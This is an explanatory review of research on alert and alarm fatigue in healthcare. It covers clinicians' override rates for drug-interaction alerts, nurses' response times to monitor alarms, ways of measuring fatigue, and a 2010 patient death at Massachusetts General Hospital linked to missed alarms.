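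Wright and colleagues made the largest count, collecting every interaction alert shown in 2016 at ten US healthcare organizations. Clinicians overrode 91% of the 3,096,348 alerts. One organization produced nearly half of them, but this did not distort the result much, because the median override rate across the ten organizations was 90%. The lowest rate was 65%.

More recent override rates are no lower, though they cover medication alerts of every kind. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that clinicians saw 850,672 such alerts in 2023 and overrode 98% of them. Pharmacists saw more of them than any other group, so override rates don't always measure doctors' behavior.

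### Two years of "very severe" alerts in Leuven

The 1,995-bed Leuven hospital analyzed its most serious interaction alerts, labeled "very severe", from January 2019 to January 2021. A working group of doctors and pharmacists had decided which interactions belonged in this category. To continue with an order, the doctor had to type a reason and confirm it with a password.

Doctors wrote 4.24 million prescriptions in that time and received 38,409 of these alerts, fewer than one for every hundred prescriptions. They overrode 88.2% of them. So a high override rate does not require a constant stream of alerts, and having to type a reason does not prevent one. (Doctors also received less serious interaction alerts, which the study did not count.)

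Pharmacists at the hospital checked overrides every day except Sunday and contacted the doctor if they thought something should change. They reviewed 14,320 overrides during the study and made a recommendation in 453 cases, or 3.2%. Doctors accepted 79.2% of the recommendations.

The 3.2% average makes Leuven's other alerts look less useful than they were, because it includes two very common types of alert that were mostly irrelevant. Overrides of alerts about combining two blood thinners made up 57% of the reviews, and pharmacists intervened in 1.1% of them. For pairs of QT-prolonging drugs, they intervened in 3.7%. Without these two groups, there were 219 recommendations for 2,202 overrides, a rate of about 10%. For statins combined with certain antibiotics in clarithromycin's class, the rate was 12.6%.

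Even the blood-thinner alert was sometimes correct. In 88 of the 8,159 overrides that pharmacists reviewed, the patient had active prescriptions for both drugs and was at high risk of major bleeding. The doctors had typed the usual explanation, that the two treatments did not overlap, but they accepted all 88 of the pharmacists' recommendations, which suggests they had not meant to prescribe both. The researchers regard these cases as a strong sign of alert fatigue.

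In the survey, 56 doctors named this alert the least useful and 53 named it the most useful. Most respondents (88.4%) found the whole system at least moderately useful, but only about one doctor in ten replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the system.

### How reviewers decide whether an override was wrong

Research teams usually write criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and their own clinical experience. A pharmacist or doctor then reads the patient's record and applies the criteria. A second reviewer often does the same independently, and the two discuss any disagreements or ask a third reviewer.

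The reviewers usually agree with each other. In the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.97. But this only shows that each team applies its own criteria consistently. Another team using different criteria might agree equally well and reach a very different result.

Reviewers in Boston appear to have disagreed about the same overridden alerts. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 68.2% of interaction overrides in primary care appropriate. Poly and colleagues also list a second study of outpatient prescribing, covering the same three years, in which reviewers judged only 12% appropriate. Doctors had overridden 60.2% of interaction alerts in both studies, so the two teams probably drew on the same set of alerts.

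The teams reviewed different overrides, however. The first team took eight from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so its sample is unrepresentative too. A doctor and a pharmacist first judged whether each override was appropriate, based mainly on the drug pair. Overriding an alert about sildenafil (Viagra) and nitroglycerin, for example, was inappropriate because blood pressure can fall sharply. Another member of the team then read the records of the 338 appropriate overrides and found that in 214 cases the clinicians had done what they said they would do. Counting only those 214 as appropriate lowers the share of appropriate overrides from 68.2% to 43.1%.

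Results for hospital patients are more moderate. In a 793-bed hospital between 2009 and 2012, reviewers judged 62% of overrides of drug-interaction alerts appropriate, according to the table compiled by Poly and colleagues. At the same hospital, the share was about 98% for duplicate-drug alerts but only 2.2% for alerts suggesting a different drug or dose because of the patient's kidney function.

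### Overrides and harm in intensive care

Between July 2016 and April 2017, clinicians in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital overrode 88.5% of 24,231 medication alerts of five kinds, including 91.9% of the drug-interaction alerts. Two pharmacists reviewed 2,448 overrides, about three quarters of them for drug interactions. They judged 81.6% of all the reviewed overrides appropriate, and 82% of those for interactions.

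The researchers then followed 1,636 cases in which the patient received the drug. Two other reviewers, who did not know the pharmacists' verdicts, looked for injuries that the drug could have caused. They found 56 adverse drug events, judging 4 definite and 52 possible. The rate was 16.5 per 100 after inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 after appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override.

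One of the possible events was fatal. The patient arrived with a QTc of 535 milliseconds, far above normal, and was taking the antiviral ritonavir. A clinician overrode an alert about adding trazodone, and the patient was also receiving quetiapine for agitation. The patient went into ventricular fibrillation, had a cardiac arrest, and died a few days later. The reviewers could not tell whether the drugs were responsible.

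The sixfold difference suggests that reviewers can distinguish riskier overrides from safer ones, but it doesn't show that obeying the alerts would have prevented the harm. Of the 56 events, 36 were cases of QT prolongation, and the researchers counted any QTc above 500 milliseconds as an event even if the patient had no symptoms. The criteria for judging overrides also included the patient's QTc before treatment. A patient who started with a long QTc was therefore more likely to have an override classed as inappropriate and more likely to exceed 500 milliseconds, regardless of the drug's effect. The statistical model did not adjust for this.

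The estimate is also less precise than it looks, because the published confidence interval for the odds ratio (4.63 to 7.71) is narrower than 56 events would normally produce.

Two related studies also found that adverse drug events were more likely after inappropriate overrides than after appropriate ones. Wong, Amato, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in the intensive care unit*, found only seven such events in their sample. Edrees and colleagues found that events followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones, a twofold difference rather than a sixfold one.

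A stronger test would compare patients whose doctors receive interaction alerts with similar patients whose doctors do not. The review *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* searched for such comparisons up to the end of 2024. It found only eight and described the effect on patients as unproven.

### Why the share of wrong overrides runs from 3.2% to over 90%

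O'Sullivan and colleagues report that between 3.2% and more than 90% of overrides were inappropriate, depending on the study. The low figure matches the one from Leuven, where pharmacists were deciding whether to contact a doctor about a current patient. If the doctor had overridden the alert and then stopped one of the drugs or ordered an ECG, the pharmacist might have found nothing left to correct. Leuven's 3.2% is therefore the share of overrides that still needed attention when a pharmacist reviewed them, which is not quite the same as the share that were mistakes.

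Studies of only the most dangerous drug pairs can find very high rates of inappropriate overrides. Edrees and colleagues judged only 0.5% of overrides of the highest-severity alerts to be appropriate. The hospital had previously blocked these pairs with hard stops, which clinicians could not simply override, so its experts had already decided that the drugs should almost never be prescribed together.

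The overall result of that study, that 45.4% of overrides were appropriate, was also affected by the choice of sample. The researchers reviewed all 193 overrides of highest-severity alerts but only 371 of the 15,125 others, and judged 68.7% of those 371 appropriate. Overrides of highest-severity alerts made up a third of the reviewed sample but only about 1% of all overrides. Weighting the two groups by their real numbers would raise the appropriate share to roughly 68%.

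| Overrides reviewed | Inappropriate | What the reviewers judged |
|---|---|---|
| Leuven, very severe alerts | 3.2% | Whether the doctor still needed to change something |
| Boston intensive care, 2016–17 | 18% | The patient's record, against written criteria |
| Boston primary care, 2009–11 | 31.8% | Mainly the danger of the drug pair |
| Edrees and colleagues, all high-priority alerts | 54.6% | Written criteria, with the most dangerous pairs overrepresented |
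| Boston outpatients, 2009–11 | 88% | Written criteria for each alert type |
| Edrees and colleagues, highest-severity alerts only | 99.5% | Pairs that the hospital had previously blocked |

Some of the extreme figures are also poorly supported. Poly and colleagues report that the share of interaction overrides that were appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across studies. The 0% comes from a study of how clinicians used the override reason "inaccurate warning", for which Villa Zapata and colleagues list only 15 interaction overrides. The 95% doesn't match Poly and colleagues' own table, where the highest figure for interaction alerts is 84%.

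### The reasons clinicians enter

Hospitals have several purposes in asking doctors why they overrode an alert. The answer can show the pharmacist that the doctor saw the warning, which may save a phone call, and it can serve as evidence if a patient later sues. Having to answer may make the doctor reconsider. The answers could also help the hospital find alerts to improve or remove, but only if the answers are accurate.

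Wright and colleagues found 177 different override reasons on the menus of the ten organizations they studied, with 3 options on one menu and 100 on another. Half of the reasons (89) had nothing to do with drug interactions, often because the hospital used one list for every kind of medication alert. Clinicians chose these irrelevant reasons 84,911 times, most likely as a quick way to close the alert. Examples include "Patient is NOT pregnant" and "Barrett's esophagus", a condition of the gullet.

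Free-text reasons are not necessarily better, since earlier studies found that clinicians who had to type a reason often entered a space or random characters. Wright and colleagues did not collect typed reasons because these often contained confidential patient information and sometimes passwords.

The most common type of reason, a promise to monitor the patient or take precautions, made up about 40% of the reasons entered, even though only five of the ten organizations offered it. "Will monitor" was also the most common choice in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, at 33% of overrides in one hospital. In the Boston intensive care units, clinicians gave a reason for only 28% of interaction overrides, and two thirds of those reasons were "will monitor". The hospital could learn very little from that answer, because intensive care staff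 monitor every patient closely anyway.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined whether clinicians who overrode an alert with the reason "will monitor as recommended" then did the monitoring. The researchers set a deadline for each test, such as three weeks for an INR and two weeks for a blood level of the heart drug digoxin. Of 121 appropriate overrides with this reason, only 43 (35.5%) led to the monitoring. Clinicians who said that the patient already tolerated the combination were right more often. In 63 of 78 such cases, the patient had been taking the newer drug for at least five half-lives, long enough for its level in the blood to settle.

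Some of the missing tests were probably oversights. Only one organization in Wright and colleagues' study let clinicians order the test from the alert, and only for a small number of interactions. Otherwise, the clinician had to finish the prescription and then remember to order the promised test separately.

In Geneva, where doctors only had to click "continue", monitoring was much more common. Within seven days of an overridden QT alert, 92% of patients on the geriatric ward and 81% on the orthopedic ward had an ECG. The alerts may not explain these rates, because there was no comparison group and hospitals often perform ECGs on elderly patients for other reasons. Only five of the ECG orders mentioned QT risk. Doctors changed the treatment of only three of the 154 patients, and all three had a QTc above 500 milliseconds on the ECG that followed the alert.

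Clinicians also give override reasons that pass responsibility to someone else. In Wright and colleagues' study, some chose "defer to pharmacist" or "defer to primary physician" for orders they had placed themselves. The software did not necessarily notify the pharmacist or physician.

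## Why clinicians answer late or not at all

At the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, nurses on the general ward took a median of 9.8 minutes to check on a child after a potentially critical alarm that sounded while no clinician was in the room. In the intensive care unit, the median was 3.3 minutes. Bonafide and colleagues timed these responses on video for *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*. They counted an alarm as potentially critical if its type alone could signal an emergency, including any alarm for a vital sign outside its limits. Delays like these have three main explanations, and each suggests a different remedy.

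### Desensitization, triage and lack of time

Desensitization means that repeated exposure dulls a person's reaction to alarms. If it is the main cause, clinicians should respond more slowly as exposure builds up, to important alarms as well as trivial ones. They should respond faster again if there are fewer alarms.

Triage means that clinicians judge how likely an alarm is to matter and respond accordingly. On the Philadelphia ward, about 99 in 100 alarms about a patient's condition needed no action, so it is reasonable for a nurse to finish giving a medicine before checking on one. If triage is the main cause of late responses, clinicians should vary their response times based on clues about the patient and the alarm, and they should respond quickly to alarms that matter even on days with many alarms. Removing alarms would then help only if it made clinicians more likely to believe the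 remaining ones.

A nurse may also want to respond but be unable to leave another patient. In that case, delays would probably depend on staffing and workload, and would affect important alarms too. Extra staff would then help more than quieter monitors.

The explanations overlap. In laboratory experiments, people tend to match their response rate to an alarm's reliability, answering about a quarter of the time if a quarter of the alarms are genuine. This could be desensitization or triage, depending on whether the person does it knowingly. Alarms that need action are rare, but they offer the best test, because good triage should keep responses to them fast, while desensitization and lack of time should slow them.

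### The first Philadelphia video study

Between August 2012 and July 2013, Bonafide and colleagues filmed 210 hours of 36 nurses caring for 40 children. Half of the children were in intensive care with heart or lung failure, and half were on the general ward. For each alarm, the researchers counted the non-actionable alarms from the same child's equipment in the previous two hours and timed how long the nurse took to enter the room or look in through a window or door. They could use only the 647 alarms that sounded after two hours of filming.

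| Unit and non-actionable alarms in the past two hours | Alarms timed | Observed median (minutes) | Time until nurses had answered 75% (minutes) | Modeled response time (minutes, with 95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2.8 (1.9–3.8) |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 5.3 (4.0–6.7) |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.5 (4.3–12.7) |
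| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 (6.3–9.1) |
| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 11.5 (9.6–13.3) |
| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 57.6 | 15.6 (11.0–20.1) |

A regression estimated how much each level of exposure lengthened response time. Modeled response time doubled on the ward, from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes, and tripled in intensive care, from 2.8 to 8.5 minutes. In both units, the difference between the two groups with the most exposure could have been due to chance.

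On the ward, the median observed response time in the noisiest group was 8.3 minutes, slightly shorter than in the quietest group. The increase in response times came entirely from the slower responses, as nurses took almost an hour or longer to answer a quarter of the alarms. If nurses had become less attentive in general, the typical response should have slowed too. A few long absences seem a more likely explanation, because when a nurse spends an hour with another patient, every alarm in the unattended room during that hour gets a slow response.

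The intensive care results fit desensitization better, because the median response time rose from 1.6 to 16.0 minutes, and the slower times rose too. But the noisiest intensive care group contained only 27 alarms.

The sample was too small for the researchers to adjust for any characteristic of the nurses or patients. A child who is well enough to kick may set off many alarms, and a nurse who knows this has good reason not to hurry. A nurse with a very sick second patient may respond slowly for reasons unrelated to alarms. Slow responses could also increase the number of alarms, because a loose sensor can keep setting them off until someone fixes it.

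The choice of nurses and the presence of cameras may also have affected the result. The researchers first approached nurses whose patients had the most alarms, and they filmed only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Four of the 36 nurses said they responded faster because of the cameras. Bonafide and colleagues called the work exploratory and said the result was consistent with alarm fatigue but needed a larger study.

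### The second Philadelphia video study

The same group ran that larger study between July 2014 and November 2015. They filmed 551 hours of care by 38 nurses for 100 children on a medical unit, and this time they adjusted for differences between nurses and patients. The children's monitors produced 11,745 alarms, and 50 of them, about one in 235, were actionable. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) gives the main comparisons from the paper, which was published in *JAMA Pediatrics*.

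| Faster responses | Minutes | Slower responses | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Alarm for any other condition | 10.4 |
| Nurse with one patient | 3.5 | Nurse with more patients | 10.6 |
| Nurse with less than a year's experience | 4.4 | Nurse with a year or more | 8.8 |
| Patient of the complex care service | 5.3 | Other patients | 11.1 |
| Patient whose earlier alarms had needed intervention | 5.5 | Patient with no such earlier alarms | 10.7 |
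| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family in the room | 11.7 |

In the second study, the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time, although the first study seemed to have found that it did. The second study was larger and better controlled, so the first study's ward result probably reflected something its model left out. The second study did not include intensive care, so it did not test the first study's stronger result there.

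Most of the comparisons in the table are what we would expect if nurses triage alarms. A relative in the room can call for help, a lethal rhythm needs an immediate response, and a child who needed help earlier may need it again. Bonafide and colleagues think nurses use clues like these to estimate, mostly by intuition, whether an alarm means a child's life is in danger. In their first paper, they predicted the effect of earlier interventions but had too few cases to test it.

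Staffing had one of the largest effects, which supports the lack-of-time explanation. Other factors may account for part of this effect, because hospitals usually assign a nurse to a single patient when that patient is very sick, and that nurse is also likely to be nearby. Response times also got a little longer with each hour of a shift, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*. Ordinary tiredness, a backlog of work or the alarms already heard that day could explain the increase, but the study could not separate these causes.

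Nurses responded to the 50 actionable alarms in under one minute on average. The hospital concluded that they were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would be important. These fast responses are the best evidence in either study that nurses triage alarms, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that nurses had stopped paying attention.

In the first study, however, an alarm counted as actionable if someone intervened or if the reviewers thought someone should have. If a child's oxygen level drops for two minutes and then recovers, a nurse who arrives in the first minute may give oxygen, which makes the alarm actionable, while a nurse who arrives after ten minutes finds nothing to do. If the second study used the same definition, some alarms may have counted as actionable only because nurses responded quickly, which would exaggerate the nurses' skill. One dangerous delay can also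 go unnoticed in an average over 50 alarms.

The study doesn't rule out desensitization that builds up over months or years. The researchers suggested that long-term exposure might matter more than recent exposure, in a conclusion quoted in HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. HealthDay used this suggestion as its 2017 headline, *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time*. But the closest measure of long-term exposure in the published comparisons is the nurse's experience. Nurses in their first year responded twice as fast as the others, which could equally mean that years of alarms had desensitized the experienced nurses or that they were better at recognizing alarms that could wait.

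### How nurses explain ignoring an alarm

In *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), observers followed nine nurses at another large children's hospital and asked them to think aloud whenever they noticed an alarm. The nurses noticed 45 alarms from outside the patient's room and went in for only 15 of them. For the rest, they said the alarm had been brief, they had just examined the child, or a parent or another clinician was in the room. Of the 207 responses the observers recorded inside and outside the rooms, 14 led to a clinical intervention.

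A nurse who has to think aloud will tend to give a reason, so the method favors explanations like these, which sound like triage. The nurses didn't mention most of the alarms. In the sessions with complete data, the monitors recorded 483 alarms and the observers recorded 175 responses. The nurses may have judged the other alarms unimportant without saying so, or not heard them. Twice, a nurse remarked that she could not hear her other patients' alarms from the room she was in.

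A Dutch neonatal intensive care unit sent every critical alarm to the nurse's handheld device, so nurses didn't need to hear the monitor itself. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* reports on a total of 2,369 hours of camera observation in the rooms of ten infants there. When the nurse was outside the room, someone entered within 90 seconds for only 26% of the critical alarms.

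This is less worrying given how briefly the alarms lasted. Half of the low-oxygen alarms that sounded while the nurse was out of the room ended within ten seconds, whereas nurses who came within 90 seconds took a median of 55 seconds. Most of these alarms would have ended before anyone could reach the infant. The odds of a response rose by 15% for every extra 20 seconds the alarm lasted, so the nurses seem to have waited to see whether a problem would resolve. They were also more likely to respond to a slow heart rate than to low oxygen, and much less likely to respond to a ventilator alarm.

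Nurses responded faster to clinically unstable infants and more slowly to those with chronic illness. Exposure to a given infant's alarms did not explain the pattern. The infant with the fewest recorded alarms, 75, had the lowest response rate of the ten, although with so few infants this could be a coincidence.

### What happens when the number of alarms changes

If alarms wear people down, staff should respond more slowly in noisy hours. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* tested this with two months of alarm data from three Swedish hospitals. Staff confirmed alarms by pressing a button on the monitor. They took a median of 11 seconds for the most severe alarms and 132 seconds for less severe alarms about a patient's condition.

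Staff took one second longer to confirm the most severe alarms for every 128 extra alarms in an hour, a negligible difference. They took one second longer to confirm less severe alarms for every 4.8 extra alarms, so 100 extra alarms in an hour would add about 21 seconds. This is what one would expect if staff prioritize urgent alarms and let the others wait.

The study may have hidden a larger effect because departments had more staff when they had more alarms, and the researchers did not measure how many alarms each nurse heard. The outcome was also only a button press, and someone can silence an alarm in 11 seconds without assessing the patient. The researchers could not tell which alarms were valid.

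Interviews with 20 of the staff pointed to shared responsibility as a cause of delay, one that has little to do with fatigue, triage or lack of time. Nobody had the job of watching the central monitors, and almost everyone thought the whole team was responsible for the alarms. One doctor said that when the nurse was away, the assistant nurse and the doctor might both ignore an alarm because each assumed it was someone else's problem. The staff disagreed about fatigue. Some thought frequent alarms delayed responses to patients, while others believed their colleagues still reacted quickly to the severe ones.

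Medical Xpress (2017) reported on a hospital project that reduced alarms from heart monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators to see whether responses would get faster. Four months after the changes, alarms had fallen by over 70%, from 4.5 to 1.3 per patient per hour, but response times had not improved.

This result counts against desensitization, but triage doesn't easily explain it either. If the project removed mostly unimportant alarms, staff who were triaging should have answered the remaining ones faster. Perhaps they were too busy, or four months was too short for them to learn that the alarms had become more reliable. The test was also weak, because observers worked in 20-minute intervals. At 1.3 alarms per patient per hour, each interval would contain fewer than one alarm for every two patients, so the observers may have seen too few responses to detect a modest improvement.

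The evidence suggests that nurses answer late or not at all mainly because they triage alarms, with staffing as an important second cause. Recent exposure to alarms seems to have little effect on its own, at least outside intensive care. But a nurse who relies on clues to triage will sometimes be slow to reach a patient whose emergency looks like a loose sensor.

### Doctors and repeated reminders

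Software logs let researchers study far more responses to alerts than they could film at the bedside. Ancker and colleagues used such logs to compare two explanations. The first, cognitive overload, is that clinicians receive too much information to pick out what is relevant, especially when their work is complex. The second, desensitization, is that clinicians respond less and less to the same alert over time.

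A study of 3.5 years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in New York covered 326,203 drug alerts and 1,266,325 reminders. The reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record and recommended care such as a vaccine or a diabetes test. Clinicians accepted a median of 19.4% of these reminders.

Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the first reminder, compared with 52% when they had accepted it.

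Ancker and colleagues think these results support the overload explanation. But a repeated reminder is less likely to be useful because the clinician has already considered it, so ignoring it may be a sensible way to prioritize. The researchers could not check whether individual overrides were appropriate. They also found that clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which doesn't fit a simple overload explanation.

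To test for desensitization, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, which recommended flu vaccination for older patients. That decline probably occurred because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders is a small sample, however, and in an earlier study they cite, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

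The number of patients and visits per year had no effect on acceptance, but this does not rule out lack of time as a factor, because the study did not measure time pressure during a visit. The yearly totals mainly show how much a clinician worked for the organization. A part-time doctor with rushed appointments could have a lower total than a full-time doctor with longer ones. Junior doctors who spoke to Newton and colleagues did name time pressure and poor timing as causes of fatigue. One dismissed alerts about a patient's resuscitation status because they appeared on opening the record for a different purpose.

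The drug alerts are less informative because clinicians accepted under 1% of them, and the rate could hardly be lower. However, nurse practitioners accepted drug alerts more than four times as often as doctors did, after adjustment for patient complexity. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology and may therefore rely more on the software. If so, the response to an alert depends partly on how much the clinician already knows, as expected under the triage explanation.

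### A slow decline in Los Angeles

The best evidence for a long-term effect comes from a single alert at UCLA Health, a large academic health system. The alert appeared when a patient's questionnaire answers indicated at least mild depression. Doctors could add a diagnosis, open a link to guidance, confirm that they had dealt with the matter, or carry on working without responding to it. Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*, tracked the alert for 41 months, across 55,649 visits to 418 doctors.

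At first, doctors used the depression alert in 50% to 60% of visits. In June 2019, the average number of other alerts in the same visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. Use of the depression alert then declined gradually over many months. The decline began before a major software upgrade that November and before the pandemic closures of March 2020, so neither can have started it.

Murad and colleagues then counted the non-medication alerts each doctor had seen in the 90 days before each visit. Doctors who had seen more than 720 had 62% lower odds of using the depression alert than those who had seen fewer than 125. Doctors who had seen between 125 and 333 used it slightly more than the least exposed group, so use did not decline steadily as exposure rose. Other alerts in the same visit had a smaller effect. The odds were 22% lower with three or more than with none.

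These results are compatible with the second Philadelphia study, which looked back only two hours. They are also compatible with Ancker's finding on new reminders, because a doctor may tire of alerts in general without tiring of any one alert faster than the others.

However, the 90-day count is partly a measure of workload, because doctors who see more patients also see more alerts. The effect remained when the researchers compared each doctor only with their own results at other times, so fixed differences between doctors can't explain it, but busier periods in the same doctor's work still could. The researchers also did not adjust for the calendar date, so any other change after mid-2019 that made doctors less interested in the alert could have contributed.

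A doctor who ignored the alert but prescribed an antidepressant in the usual way counted as not responding, so the response rate doesn't measure how often doctors treated depression. Doctors were less likely to use the alert for patients whose depression was already on record, and more likely to use it for patients with more severe symptoms. So although the study supports alert fatigue, doctors were still distinguishing between patients.

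### Measuring fatigue itself

None of these studies measured alert fatigue directly. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked in 22 systematic reviews of alerts for doctors for explicit criteria for deciding whether fatigue was present. Only one review had any, and it used the number of alerts, which is a possible cause of fatigue rather than a measure of it.

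Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues explain why a high override rate is a poor measure of fatigue. A clinician who has stopped reading alerts because of fatigue can be expected to override every kind of alert at a similar rate. If override rates differ greatly between kinds, the clinician is probably still telling them apart, though not necessarily correctly.

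In one study, drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides overall. This suggests that doctors were underestimating interactions in particular, perhaps because the alerts were badly designed. Showing fewer interaction alerts might reduce fatigue, but if doctors are misjudging the danger, making it clearer would be better than removing alerts, which could leave some patients unprotected.

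Philadelphia nurses responded to lethal-rhythm alarms about nine times as fast as to other alarms, and Swedish staff confirmed severe alarms twelve times as fast as less severe ones. People who had stopped noticing alarms would not show such large differences. Clinicians' response to the drug alerts in New York is harder to interpret. They overrode almost all of them, which could mean that they were fatigued or that almost all the alerts were irrelevant.

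Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after controlling for other influences. They present the measure as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

No study described here meets all of its conditions. Murad and colleagues come closest, with a stable baseline, a long decline and adjustment for many characteristics of doctors and patients, but they counted clicks without judging whether a click was needed. Ancker and colleagues also followed responses over time without judging whether they were appropriate. The Philadelphia researchers did judge which alarms needed action, but they had no baseline from before the nurses' exposure began. The Swedish study had neither a baseline nor any check on the alarms. A chart review that Ancker and colleagues cite did judge whether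 overrides were appropriate. It found that doctors made more inappropriate overrides when more non-critical alerts appeared at the same time, which suggests overload at one moment but doesn't show a sustained decline.

Meeting the conditions for bedside alarms would take a very large study. Suppose nurses respond appropriately to 90% of actionable alarms at first and to 80% later. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 200 actionable alarms from each period. The second Philadelphia study found 50 in 551 hours, so at that rate researchers would have to film for about 4,400 hours. Including non-actionable alarms would supply plenty of data, but they would then have to decide how quickly a nurse ought to respond to an alarm that turned out not to matter.

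The proposal also needs a baseline from before staff were exposed to the alerts, and a hospital that has used the same alerts for ten years lacks one. It would miss responses that were poor from the first day, because they would not show up as a decline. It would work best where a hospital is about to introduce a new system or make a large change to an old one.

### What questionnaires add

Questionnaires are a much cheaper way to study fatigue, and they can detect strain that doesn't appear in response times. Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues surveyed 70 nurses at a university hospital in Munich with the Charité Alarm Fatigue Questionnaire (*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, 2025). The questionnaire has nine statements, each scored from 0 to 4. The nurses averaged 17.7 out of 36, or 49%, which the researchers describe as moderate to high fatigue.

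Five of the statements are about how alarms affect the nurses themselves, for example by disrupting their concentration, work or sleep, or giving them headaches. Thirty-seven percent of the nurses agreed that too many alarms gave them physical symptoms. These symptoms are a reason to reduce alarms even if every patient gets a prompt response.

The other four statements are mostly about how the ward is run, such as whether staff adjust alarm limits to suit each patient. The item that added most to the average score was about whether the ward regularly updated and shared its alarm-handling instructions. A ward could therefore lower its fatigue score by circulating updated instructions. The answers to these four statements were also not very consistent (Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well a scale's items agree, was 0.53, and researchers usually want at least 0.70).

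The nurses also rated their fatigue from 0 to 100%, and these ratings correlated moderately with the questionnaire scores (r = 0.52). Both measures are self-reports, and neither was compared with how the nurses responded to alarms. Nurses with more than a year's intensive care experience did not score significantly higher than newer ones. Only six of the newer nurses completed every item, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

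The Dutch neonatal study unusually combined a questionnaire with film from the same unit. The nurses considered most critical alarms clinically relevant and did not feel they received more alarms than they could handle in a shift. But on film, nurses who were out of the room went to the infant within 90 seconds for only about one in four critical alarms.

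## Patient harm from missed alarms and the rules that followed

Most late responses to alarms harm nobody, because most alarms need no action. When a patient is harmed, any investigation usually finds more than one failure. In two well-known American cases, a death in Boston in 2010 and a drug overdose in San Francisco in 2013, staff missed or dismissed warnings, but other failures also contributed.

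### A death in Boston

*Did you hear an alarm?* (Bryan, Hopkins and Holden, 2012) is Massachusetts General Hospital's own account of the first case. An 89-year-old man with atrial fibrillation needed abdominal surgery. During the operation he developed complete heart block, in which electrical signals from the heart's upper chambers no longer reach the lower chambers. Doctors treated it with drugs and a temporary pacing wire, and removed the wire in the recovery room. He spent more than a day in coronary intensive care with a steady heart rate and then moved to a surgical ward, still on a monitor. Doctors planned to give him a permanent pacemaker on the fifth day after surgery.

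On the fourth day he was walking in the hall with a nurse's help, and his family visited. Less than an hour after the visit, at about 10:15 a.m., staff found him in bed without a pulse and not breathing, and could not revive him.

The monitoring system's log showed that two alarms had sounded at the central station, a two-beep warning for low oxygen saturation and a long alarm for a slow heart rate. According to The Boston Globe's *Alarm fatigue linked to patient's death at Massachusetts General Hospital* (2010), the patient's heart slowed and then stopped over 20 minutes. Ten nurses were on duty, and none could recall hearing the beeps or seeing the messages on three hallway signs.

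When the patient's heart stopped, the system should have sounded its loudest alarm, a three-beep crisis alarm. It did not, because someone had turned off his lethal-rhythm alarms at the central station. The volume on his bedside monitor was also off. Both screens displayed a message that the rhythm alarms were off, but the nurses did not recognize it. They had used the system for only eight months and believed it would always sound for a lethal rhythm.

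The hospital never found out who had turned the alarms off. In *Heart alarm was off; device issues spotlight a growing national problem* (Kowalczyk, 2010), its chief nurse suggested that someone might have meant only to pause them during an earlier crisis. Bryan and colleagues state that the alarms were working when the patient was admitted two days earlier, so someone probably turned them off during his stay on the ward.

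The signals staff missed were therefore the two warnings, and it is hard to tell how much alarm fatigue contributed. Nurses on the unit told state investigators that constant alarms had desensitized them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death. But the hospital also found that staff could not always hear alarms when a unit was busy. A nurse who hears a beep and disregards it may later remember it no better than a nurse who never heard it. The two warnings also sounded the same, so a nurse who had noticed the oxygen alarm could not have told by ear that the patient's heart was now slowing.

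The disabled crisis alarm was a separate failure that fixing alarm fatigue would not have corrected. Nurses in the second Philadelphia study reached patients about a minute after a lethal-rhythm alarm, so a crisis alarm would probably have brought someone quickly. But it might have sounded only near the end. The slow-heart-rate warning could have given doctors more time, perhaps enough to start pacing his heart again.

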